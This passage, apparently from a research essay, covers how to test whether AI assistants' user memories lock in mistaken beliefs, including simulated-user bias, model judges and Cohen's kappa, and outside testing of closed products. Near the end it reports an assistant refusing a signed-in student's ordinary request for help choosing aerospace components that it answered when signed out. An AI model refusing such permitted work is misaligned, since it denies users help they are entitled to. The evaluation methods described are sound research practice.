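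Such simulated users differ from people in ways that matter here. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated users gave more information up front and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulated users, were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

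It is hard to predict which way this would bias a lock-in test. A simulated statistician might mention her class in the first message, leaving nothing to misread. Or she might politely accept beginner's answers that a real statistician would object to, which would give the system less contrary evidence. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderate ones.

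A simulated user who keeps repeating the same correction would make a system look easier to fix than it is, because real people give up. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a companion that infers its users' emotions over several days, nine participants said that their corrections did not last or that they eventually stopped making them.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Real conversations would be better, but privacy makes them hard to collect. *Fortunate Recall* reported that no published benchmark used natural personal conversations over many sessions. *RealCompanion* (2026), which appeared a month later, is built on real conversations over time. However, nobody may know the right answer for a real conversation, whereas someone who invents a statistician for a test decides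 how much statistics she knows.

### Model judges

Searching for the word "novice" would miss "new to the subject", so someone has to read the summaries. With hundreds of runs, that will usually be another model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges and found that simple agreement with people makes them look better than they are. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

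κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If 10 of 100 summaries call the statistician a novice, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with people on 90 of them. Chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is zero. On one common benchmark, the best judge agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of 0.51.

A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, two judges each gave almost the same verdicts as before but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Having the judge label one summary at a time avoids that bias because there is no pair to compare.

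A judge can also make more errors in one version of the test than in another. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a model judged whether answers were safe. It agreed with people on 95.5% of answers written without memory and 86.8% of those written with it. Most of the extra errors were false alarms, which rose from 4.5% of safe answers to 16.5%. If a judge's rate of wrongly finding "novice" were 12 percentage points higher in the planted summaries than in the others, the lock-in score would rise even if lock-in had not. People should therefore check a sample from each version, without knowing which version they are reading.

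Summaries that mix current and outdated details are hard to judge, and they may be the ones that matter most. The judge in *EvalMem* (2026) matched people's labels 96.7% of the time, but its few errors included long answers that contained both the correct value and outdated details. "Novice in statistics, curious about mixed models" is a similar mixture. The scoring guide needs a rule for these cases, such as counting the entry as present unless the summary marks it as no longer true.

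### Testing a closed product

Someone outside the company can control what they type and observe what comes back, which is also how *MEMPROBE* tests memory systems. They can't plant a mistaken entry directly, because typing "I'm a novice" into the box for corrections would create a statement by the user, which there is good reason to protect during updates. Instead, they have to send an ambiguous request and wait for the product to make the mistake itself.

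Each run also needs a fresh account, so 150 runs are unrealistic. An outsider could instead test just the two extreme patterns, SSTTTT and TTTTSS, with 20 accounts for each. That would reliably detect only differences of more than about 40 percentage points. The outsider should test both sets of accounts on the same days, because companies can change a model without notice. The tester also has to send the messages in separate conversations, with enough time between them for the product to update its memory.

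The behaviour test is the most practical part, because it works even when the summary is hidden or incomplete. One user in Yang's collection of public reports, an engineering student, did an informal version. The assistant refused to help choose components for an aerospace project while the student was signed in, but helped with the same request when the student was signed out. Yang notes that one such comparison cannot show that the account's history caused the difference. Twenty repeats with the history and twenty in a new account would be much better evidence.

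Outsiders can't do a full rebuild. They can roughly approximate one by giving all the messages at once to the same company's model, but without the company's own instructions. Turning ChatGPT's memory off and on may not give a true rebuild, since the process could still have access to the old summary. Outsiders can find out whether the order of someone's messages changes how a product treats that person, but they would need the company's help to find out why.
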